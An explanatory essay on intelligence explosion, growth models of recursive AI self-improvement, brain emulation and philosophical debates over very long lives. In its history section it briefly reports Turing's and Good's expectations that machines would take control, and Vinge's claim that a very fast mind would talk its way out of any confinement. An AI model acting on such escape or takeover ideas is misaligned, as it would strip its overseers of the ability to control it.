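# Intelligence explosion and posthuman minds: far greater intelligence, near-immortality and the long-run future

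## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

For about a century, writers and scientists have speculated about minds far more capable than any human's and with no fixed lifespan. Such minds might be machines, copies of human brains that run on computers, or people with altered biology. Part of the speculation has lately turned practical, because AI companies now use their own systems to write the code and run the experiments behind the next ones. If that practice feeds on itself, AI progress could speed up enormously, an outcome that usually goes by the name "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, urge governments to prepare for it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

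Four claims tend to travel together in this literature:

- Minds far above the human level are possible.
- AI that improves AI could produce them quickly.
- Such minds could last almost without end.
- Their arrival would shape the far future.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, superhuman minds might be possible but slow to arrive. The essay *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a route through germline engineering, meaning changes to DNA that children inherit. In this scenario, enhanced people design still more intelligent descendants. Each round of this feedback loop takes a human generation, so the gains add up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years.

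Rapid feedback need not produce a more intelligent mind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that several economic models of the feedback loop measure only how efficiently AI runs. In these models, the quantity of AI labour explodes because the same hardware can run ever more AI workers, but the workers don't become more intelligent.

Long life is a separate claim from great intelligence, since a digital mind of ordinary ability could outlast its hardware and an operator could delete a brilliant one within a week. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as reported in Yee's *Immortality & A Galactic Future*, sorts humanity's prospects into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Only posthumanity centres on minds of this kind. A civilisation might also build such minds and then lose them in an unrelated collapse before they had much effect.

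### Kinds of mind

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. The first such system would already outperform people at a great deal. Current models do so in many areas but, on this account, lack generality.

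A superintelligence is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but does nothing else, so it is not a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The comparison uses 2010 technology because experts with later tools might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, but it would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

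A posthuman mind, whatever its origin, has at least one general capacity far beyond what any present-day human could reach without new technology. These capacities include memory, reasoning and the ability to stay healthy and active. Someone of average intellect who stayed healthy and active for five hundred years would therefore count as posthuman. A superintelligence would also count, but that term suggests a comparison with the best a large organisation could do, rather than the best one person could do, as "posthuman" does.

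An emulation, also called an upload, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts a brain as "whole" if the model includes at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume. The five organisms it assesses include a roundworm, the smallest, with about 300 neurons, the fruit fly with about 140,000, the mouse with about 70 million and the human with about 86 billion. In neuron count alone, a human emulation would be roughly 1,200 times larger than a mouse emulation.

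The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports a belief among scientists that human emulation will eventually happen, probably in a few decades. This is a forecast from inside the field, since one of the institute's scientists helped write the emulation report. It also concerns a technical goal. Zanichelli and colleagues set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality, so an emulation could meet their standard without settling whether it is conscious or is the original person.

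Hyper-longevity means having no built-in limit to lifespan, so survival for thousands of years or far longer is possible but not guaranteed. Genewein and colleagues explain why software is the obvious candidate. A program can move to a new computer when the old one wears out. A copy preserves the memory state along with the code, so a mind restored from yesterday's backup would lose one day of memories. An operator can also halt a program and resume it much later. In a scenario they take from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, minds in a simulated world might come to regard death as a negligible loss, because they could be restored from a perfect backup.

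Near-immortality is harder to achieve for people. Someone whose body had stopped ageing would have hyper-longevity but no backups, so one bad accident could still kill them. Genewein and colleagues also warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or upload a human brain.

"Ascended mind" is a looser name for a posthuman mind, and it seems to have no established source in philosophy or AI research. The closest thing to a definition is in *Apotheonics*, a 2002 glossary page from Orion's Arm, a science-fiction setting with many authors. There, to ascend is to rise to a higher grade of mind while keeping one's earlier characteristics, whereas to transcend is to become almost unrecognisable. The glossary is inconsistent, however, because another entry applies "ascension" to any passage into posthuman existence. Another Orion's Arm page refers to "self-ascended" minds.

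The related literary term is transcendence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* treats it as a catch-all for whatever follows once intelligence exceeds human comprehension, as when whole species in Iain M. Banks's novels "Sublime" and leave matter behind. Similar language appears in non-fiction, as when the magazine Philosophy Now introduced Yee's article with a line about humanity's "technological ascension". Unlike "posthuman mind", the word "transcendence" hints at spiritual progress, or at a self that survives the change.

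### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and it now has two technical meanings that are easy to confuse, both found in papers from September 2026. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A decade of AI progress could therefore happen in a year without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

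Ord describes such a case, in which AI makes research run ten times faster but changes nothing else about its course. Society would face ten years of human-paced progress every year, with many of the same dangers, but no quantity would approach infinity. Taken literally, the definition by Chan and colleagues covers this case. However, they think an explosion from software alone also requires what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI has become sufficient to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power.

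From here on, "intelligence explosion" means years of progress compressed into months. This definition is vague, and Chan and colleagues admit that turning it into something measurable is tricky, but it describes an event that could happen. The strict definition describes a feature of certain equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity.

A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and code, with the stock of computing hardware held fixed. Researchers treat it separately because improved software can be used in further research almost at once, while better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

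Recursive self-improvement is the wider process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues fairly complain that people use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most of industrial history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. His broad usage is more convenient because we can say that recursive self-improvement is under way without implying where it leads.

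### The growth equation

Much of the later argument turns on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of AI capability on some chosen measure, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent p describes how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached: a doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^p. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that other researchers use for the returns to research effort, which is a different quantity.)

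Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), and this shows why p = 1 is the dividing line.

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0 capability grows linearly, and at p = 1/2 it grows with the square of time.

When p equals 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. This is exponential growth, as with compound interest, and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

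When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. In this equation, such growth is also hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity at a definite date.

Let p = 2 and k = 1, with A = 1 at the start, so that dA/dt = A². Moving the A terms to one side gives dA/A² = dt, and integrating from the starting point gives 1 − 1/A = t, so A = 1/(1 − t). The table compares this curve with two slower ones that have the same starting values.

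| Time t | A when p = 1/2 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last column. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes about 0.69 units, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

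Mathematicians call the point where a growth curve becomes infinite a finite-time singularity. Popular writing often uses "the Singularity" more loosely. Genewein and colleagues note that people use it for the outcome of any very rapid AI take-off, even if the growth has no mathematical singularity.

A value of p only slightly above 1 still produces a singularity, but a distant one that is hard to detect in early measurements. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, A becomes infinite at t = 10. At t = 0.9 it is about 2.57, compared with 2.46 for the exponential, and noisy data could easily hide that difference. By t = 9 the exponential has reached about 8,100, while the curve for p = 1.1 has reached ten billion. Ord warns that tiny differences near the borderline decide the long-run behaviour, and that existing measures of AI capability are rough.

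Growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity in the equation above, but not in general. Ord replaces A^p with A log A, which makes the percentage growth rate equal to log A. That rate rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential, yet A stays finite at every date. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches about 15 at t = 1, 1,600 at t = 2 and 530 million at t = 3. Rising growth rates in real data would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but rather weak evidence of hyperbolic growth.

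No physical process will follow a hyperbolic curve to infinity. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can operate only so fast. Ord still defends such models. He argues that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but cover an enormous range of capability in that time, much as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

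p may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development far more than others, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stall on the parts AI cannot speed up. They call this a growth spurt. During the spurt p would be above 1, so measuring p then would not be enough to distinguish the spurt from the start of a much larger acceleration.

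## How the idea took shape, 1929 to 2005

Writers worked out a technical scheme for near-endless life well before anyone described runaway growth in intelligence. The first detailed version, from 1929, did not need computers. A growth equation for AI did not appear until 1985.

### Brains that outlive their bodies

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the physicist J. D. Bernal (1929) tries to predict the future from tendencies he could already see in three fields: the material world, the human body, and human desires. His chapter on the body begins with a healthy person who lives for perhaps 120 years and still dies. Changing human heredity might produce new kinds of people, but Bernal expects that method to be slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do, so he proposes surgery instead.

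He reasons that thinking requires only a brain and a supply of fresh blood of the right composition. Someone whose body was failing could therefore keep the brain and discard the rest, and he notes that experimenters had already tried this on a dog. The brain would sit in a short, rigid cylinder full of fluid, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside. Its nerves would connect to microscopes, radio receivers and mechanical limbs. An ordinary life of 60 to 120 years would become a larval stage for dancing, poetry and love.

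Such a brain would last three hundred years or perhaps a thousand, until its cells gave out. To get past that limit, Bernal imagines connecting brains electrically into a compound mind whose members share memories and feelings. New members would replace those who died, and an old member's memories would pass almost completely to the others before death, so the compound mind would be immortal unless some cataclysm destroyed it. Later, synthetic parts could replace brain cells, which Bernal thinks would ensure "a practical eternity of existence". He asserts that consciousness would continue through these replacements but doesn't argue for it.

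In Bernal's scheme, living longer does not by itself make a person more intelligent. A brain in a cylinder is still the same brain, and he admits that its owner might at first perform worse than a healthy person. The larger mental gains come from the compound mind, whose members could divide up the work and perceive geological change as movement. He also expects transformed people to take charge of the medical profession that performs the transformations. This is a kind of feedback loop, but he draws no conclusion about acceleration from it.

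Bernal calls his account of the surgery a fable, but he gives the overall scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening. Perhaps a tenth of humanity would take part. The rest might keep the Earth, which could become a zoo so well managed that its inhabitants never noticed they were in one. He sets no date, so it is hard to say what would count against his estimate. In a 1968 foreword, he lists the electronic computer among the triumphs of the years since the book was written. The 1929 text has no independent thinking machines, and all its posthuman minds start out as human brains.

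The novelist Olaf Stapledon took up similar themes on a larger scale. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years, and members of several later species live for thousands of years. He acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*.

### From Turing to Good

Electronic computers raised the prospect of a posthuman mind that had never been a person. In a 1951 talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) lists the talk as an early statement of the idea that machines would take over soon after becoming intelligent.

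Turing also remarked that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. This helps his case, because much of human experts' skill is lost when they die, while machines could keep accumulating it. But he was describing machines that learn, and a machine can learn a great deal without being able to design a better machine.

The word "singularity" goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thinks von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman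 minds.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism that earlier accounts lacked. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. He expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he considered it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

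Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a way to build such a machine. He observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so he thought the main problem should be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's potential would cost only slightly more than the ordinary baby's. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

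Good also considered ways the plan could fail. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. A brain with too many neurons might also be impossible to organise, as some businesses are too big to run well, and this would limit machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that no such limit existed, and added that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it if it did.

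### Good's argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
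5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step nearly follows from the first two. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work.

The fourth step needs a premise that Good leaves unstated. As Ord points out, the process has to repeat, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. But the gains could shrink with each repetition. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, the first redesign adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, yet their total gain would never reach 20 points. An explosion requires the improved machines to keep finding large improvements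 quickly.

Good's definition also compares the machine with individual people. Large teams and whole industries build computers, so a machine that outperformed each designer individually might still make slower progress than all of them together. To overtake them, it would have to run very fast or in many copies.

The science administrator B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes Good's reply that if engineers could build such a machine, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. This reply works only if the human level is not a special threshold for machines. If intelligence became much harder to increase just above that level, doubling the budget might add very little intelligence.

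Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Both that forecast and his earlier guess of 1978 were wrong. He was more accurate about the design. He expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind, citing a biographical note Good wrote in 1998, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In the note, written in the third person, Good suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that opening sentence. He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the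 note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's long-time assistant. Good had mentioned extermination as a possible outcome as early as 1959, so his change of mind was about how likely it was.

### Solomonoff's equations

Good gave no rates of growth. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on mathematical theories of learning, supplied some in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement. He thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem-solving, which might take one to fifty years to develop. He expected machines that could improve themselves and read English within five or ten years of that theory, and a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science a few years later. Within about another ten years, he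 expected enough copies of it to match the whole community of computer scientists.

Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He argued that once the artificial community was as large as the human one, feedback would shorten the next halving to two years.

A simpler version, which does not appear in his paper, turns this into a series. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of thought by their own clocks. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. As on the p = 2 curve, the doubling times have a finite sum, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

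Solomonoff's actual model has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that one dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers:

dc/dt = Rx

(1/x)(dx/dt) = ac

The first equation means that the community grows faster when spending is higher or computers are cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant a is 0.1733, which reproduces the four-year doubling as long as c stays at 1.

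To combine the two, multiply the second equation by Rx and replace Rx on the right with dc/dt. This gives R(dx/dt) = ac(dc/dt), and integrating from the start gives R(x − 1) = a(c² − 1)/2. Since dc/dt equals Rx, it follows that

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2.

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the model behaves like the growth equation with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated the date of the model's singularity for three levels of spending.

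| R | What a year's spending buys at the starting price | Years until c is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI equal to the whole human community | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | AI equal to a tenth of it | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | AI equal to a hundredth of it | 21.51 |

An exact solution gives slightly shorter times, about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

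Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion. By 2025, falling prices would reduce that to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, the hydrogen bomb and the digital computer in a single year.

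The model omits several things that could slow the loop. The constant a never falls, so the hundredth halving of costs takes no more research effort than the first. New machines can be bought instantly at the latest price, although someone has to raise the capital, build the factory and get it working. The model also sets no minimum time for one trip around the loop, as Ord later objected. Solomonoff himself identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He could see enough new technology coming to cut costs by a few more factors of ten, but admitted that beyond that he was relying on faith in past performance.

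In one of his afterthoughts, however, he reasoned that ten separate scientists do about ten times the work of one, but a single large machine might do far more because it could share every detail of its thinking among its parts. He also suspected that he had underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of three to ten, and he expected the two corrections to partly cancel out.

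Hardware has improved much faster than Solomonoff assumed. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, doubling roughly every 1.7 years. At that rate, it increases about eleven-million-fold in forty years, whereas Solomonoff expected a thousandfold increase. His ten-million-dollar machine would have cost about a dollar by 2025. Either a human mind requires far more computing power than he supposed, or software was the harder problem, and quite possibly both are true.

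The roboticist Hans Moravec refined this approach in 1999 and 2003, with further equations in which AI labour speeds up progress in hardware. The growth these equations predict depends heavily on how knowledge translates into computing speed, and two reasonable-sounding assumptions give different results. Suppose knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing speed. If each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, speed follows the p = 2 curve. If speed rises in direct proportion to knowledge, growth is merely exponential.

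### Vinge and the limits of prediction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware. Judging by the trend in hardware, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

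Vinge argues for rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can simulate actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects minds that run such simulations much faster to differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. He calls the transition a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded".

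The word therefore means something different for Vinge than for Solomonoff. A curve can be predictable right up to the date it goes to infinity, and a new kind of mind could make the future unpredictable without any quantity becoming infinite. Vinge's claim is about the limits of human understanding. He presents it partly through the experience of science-fiction writers, who had once set their most extravagant futures millions of years ahead and now felt "an opaque wall" much closer.

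The wall can't be completely opaque, since Vinge discusses what might lie beyond it. He considers human extinction and a world in which minds of roughly human ability do minor jobs inside much larger minds. He also expects competition between the builders of AI to continue up to the transition. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people cannot predict the particular ideas of a much more intelligent mind but may be able to say something about the constraints and incentives it would face.

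Vinge also distinguishes two ways a mind could surpass people. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. At a million times human speed, it would live through a subjective year about every thirty seconds, and Vinge argues that it would eventually talk its way out of any confinement. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. Solomonoff's equations mainly describe a larger and cheaper research workforce, so they apply little to strong superhumanity.

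Vinge took the possibility of failure seriously. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as the human brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought single neurons might compute much more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If that group was right, Vinge wrote, engineers would no longer be able to manage the complexity of chip design, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The six-decade trend that Genewein and colleagues report shows no levelling off.

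Vinge's predicted window for superintelligence remains open until 2030, though no superintelligence exists yet. His prediction about the route looks less accurate. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence, through networks and better interfaces, would be a much easier way to reach superintelligence than pure AI. Genewein and colleagues examine four pathways, all of which start from AI, though one, a large collective of AI agents, resembles Vinge's network.

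### Kurzweil's dates and Nordhaus's tests

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a wide audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated long exponential trends in computing to predict that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. He predicted that the Singularity, by which he meant a profound transformation of human life through machine intelligence, would come in 2045.

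Life extension is central to Kurzweil's scheme, partly as a way for people already alive to reach the Singularity. He advised readers to use existing medicine to stay healthy until biotechnology could slow their ageing, and then to live on until nanotechnology could repair their bodies at the molecular scale. They might eventually merge with machine intelligence.

Neither of his main dates has arrived. AI has moved in the direction he predicted. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. They suggest that human-level AGI may come within a decade or less, which is compatible with 2029 but does not confirm it. The medical part of the forecast has fared worse, since no treatment available in 2026 stops human ageing.

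The sources of AI progress also differ from those the early forecasters emphasised. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from more efficient algorithms. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a sixth of the total growth, measured in doublings. Solomonoff and Vinge based their dates mainly on cheaper hardware, so if one of those dates proves right, it will be partly by luck.

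In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour. If it can replace them easily, ever cheaper computing should raise capital's share of income and make productivity grow faster and faster. Otherwise, the work computers can't do will limit economic growth. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated. Taking his tests together, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

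His data come from before the current generation of AI systems, so they can't establish whether an explosion is near in 2026. The tests would also detect a software intelligence explosion late, because AI developers could make years of progress in a few months, while other firms would need time to adopt the results and statistical agencies would need time to measure the change in productivity.

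## Whether endless life would be one person's life, and a good one: the debate since 1973

Bernal asserted without argument that consciousness would continue as synthetic parts replaced brain cells. Even if it did, the mind might no longer be the same person thousands of years later, and the person might not be glad to have lived so long. The modern debate on both points began with "The Makropulos Case", a 1973 essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams.

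### Williams's dilemma

Williams takes his example from a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept Elina Makropulos aged 42 for three hundred years. Her life has become joyless, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams doesn't think death is harmless. He distinguishes desires that assume one will be alive, such as wanting breakfast tomorrow, from "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to be alive at all. Wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up could be categorical. Death frustrates such desires, so it is normally bad for the person who dies. An endless life, he argues, would also fail them:

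1. A person has reason to want endless life only if she herself will live it, and only if it will serve the aims she has now.
2. Over an endless life, her character either stays roughly fixed or changes without limit.
3. If it stays fixed, everything that could matter to someone of that character will eventually have happened, and she will be bored.
4. If it changes without limit, whoever is alive later will not be pursuing her aims and may not even be her.
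5. She therefore has no reason to want endless life.

According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler objects that if Williams's arguments work at all, they count against any very long life, not just an endless one. Elina becomes bored within 342 years, so the dilemma applies to hyper-longevity too. But she is fictional, and Williams has no other evidence of when boredom would set in.

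The third step assumes that a person can exhaust every categorical desire. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) offers the counterexample of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish. Whether she would finish depends partly on whether the universe has a finite number of laws to discover. A mathematician would never run out of theorems to prove, but might run out of interesting ones.

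Matthew Jernberg, who hosts a podcast on the philosophy of death, raises a different objection to the fourth step. He argues that Williams in effect requires people's future selves to resemble their present ones, and that this allows for too little change. An 18-year-old student may share few aims with the woman she will be at 60, yet she has good reason to want to reach 60. Williams's defenders can reply that the student at least recognises the older woman's life as one she might grow into.

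A. G. Gorman defends the weaker conclusion that although a few people with an unusual psychology might be happy to live for ever, nobody can reasonably gamble on being one of them. How bad the gamble is depends on whether one can choose to die. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, points out that someone could have the capacity both to live a very long life and to die at any age they chose. That person would risk some tedious decades rather than an eternity of tedium.

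### Fischer on repeatable pleasures

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the American philosopher John Martin Fischer attacks Williams's third step. He grants that some pleasures are self-exhausting. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can, for example, has no reason to climb it again. But he argues that the pleasures of food, sex, music and art are repeatable. *Against Professional Philosophy* (2020) sets out his argument that even these would become boring if pursued obsessively, but could be enjoyed forever with suitable spacing. Fischer sees no reason why a varied mixture of pleasures that doesn't bore someone over eighty years must bore them later.

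In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) argue against what they call the Necessary Boredom Thesis. They distinguish desires for one's own experiences from desires that concern other people. A parent's wish for a child to thrive, for example, needn't weaken as the parent's own pleasures grow stale.

Fischer's case is strong against the claim that boredom is inevitable, since he needs only one possible person who would escape it. It is weaker as a prediction of whether real people would escape it, because the oldest person on record died at 122, and someone who heard a favourite quartet once a year for ten thousand years would hear it ten thousand times. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Pleasant experiences also may not be enough, because a person could enjoy every dinner and still find nothing that made her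 want to be alive in the next century.

Forgetting would help with boredom, since a half-forgotten quartet is partly new. But someone who keeps life fresh by forgetting also loses links to her own past, which makes it harder to say that she is still the same person.

### Scheffler on finite lives

*Death and the Afterlife* (Scheffler, Frankfurt and colleagues, 2013) combines Scheffler's lectures with comments by four other philosophers. Like Williams, Scheffler thinks immortality is undesirable. His main reason is that immortal beings could not value things as we do, rather than that they would be bored.

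Scheffler gives three reasons. People understand a life, and success in it, through stages that come to an end, as IEET explains. Much of what they care about, such as health and safety, makes sense only if they can suffer harm and loss. And because their time is scarce, they have to decide what is worth doing. Scheffler concludes, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that love, labour, achievement and the rest are values for us because of their role in finite lives. In his view, immortality would therefore undermine the values that made it look attractive.

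The point about harm and loss applies only to beings who cannot die. Hyper-longevity does not guarantee survival, and someone who had stopped ageing would lose far more years by dying in a car crash than anyone does today. A life can also have stages without having a last one, since an apprenticeship, a marriage or a career can end and make way for something else.

The argument from scarcity is harder to dismiss. *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* accepts that choosing and valuing require limits of some kind, but argues that scarce opportunities are enough and that an endless life could contain them. Suppose an immortal woman must choose between raising her daughter and joining a twenty-year expedition, because her daughter will be a child only once. Scheffler might reply that there will be other expeditions and other children. That seems right about expeditions, but another child wouldn't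 replace the daughter she loves. How much damage endless time would do therefore depends on how much of what people value is replaceable.

A person could also wish, at every age, for ten more healthy years rather than for eternity. Scheffler's argument is much weaker against this wish, and hyper-longevity could satisfy it many times.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

Williams's dilemma assumes that it matters whether the later person is really her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters may be a relation he called R, rather than identity. R consists of psychological links with the right kind of cause, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention.

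R has two parts, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links and comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections, such as those from Monday's person to Tuesday's and from Tuesday's to Wednesday's. A woman of 80 may have few direct links to herself at 8 but still be continuous with that girl.

Parfit's main argument uses an imaginary operation. Surgeons transplant the two halves of a patient's brain into two new bodies, and either half alone could sustain the patient's mental life. The patient would survive if only one transplant worked, but if both worked, two people would have equal claims to be the patient. They can't both be the patient, since they are two different people, and neither has the better claim, so the patient is identical to neither. Yet the patient's relation to each is just what it would have been if the other transplant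 had failed. Parfit concludes that both transplants succeeding can't be as bad as death, and hence that identity is not what people have reason to care about.

A critic can reject the assumption that a person survives as long as their mental life continues. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or organism does. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a longer 2010 paper, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers. Of these, 34 percent favored a psychological view of identity, 17 percent a biological view, and 12 percent the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the issue, or held some other position.

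Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness helps when considering a person who changes gradually over 10,000 years. Suppose she keeps 90 percent of her remaining memories, aims and traits from each decade to the next. After a century, 35 percent of the original ones are left. After a thousand years, about 27 in every million are left, and after ten thousand years there are effectively none. Continuity holds throughout, because each day is strongly linked to the next, but direct connectedness to her original self has vanished. She has survived if continuity is what matters, but if connectedness matters more, as Parfit believed, she has little more reason for special concern about that distant person than about a stranger.

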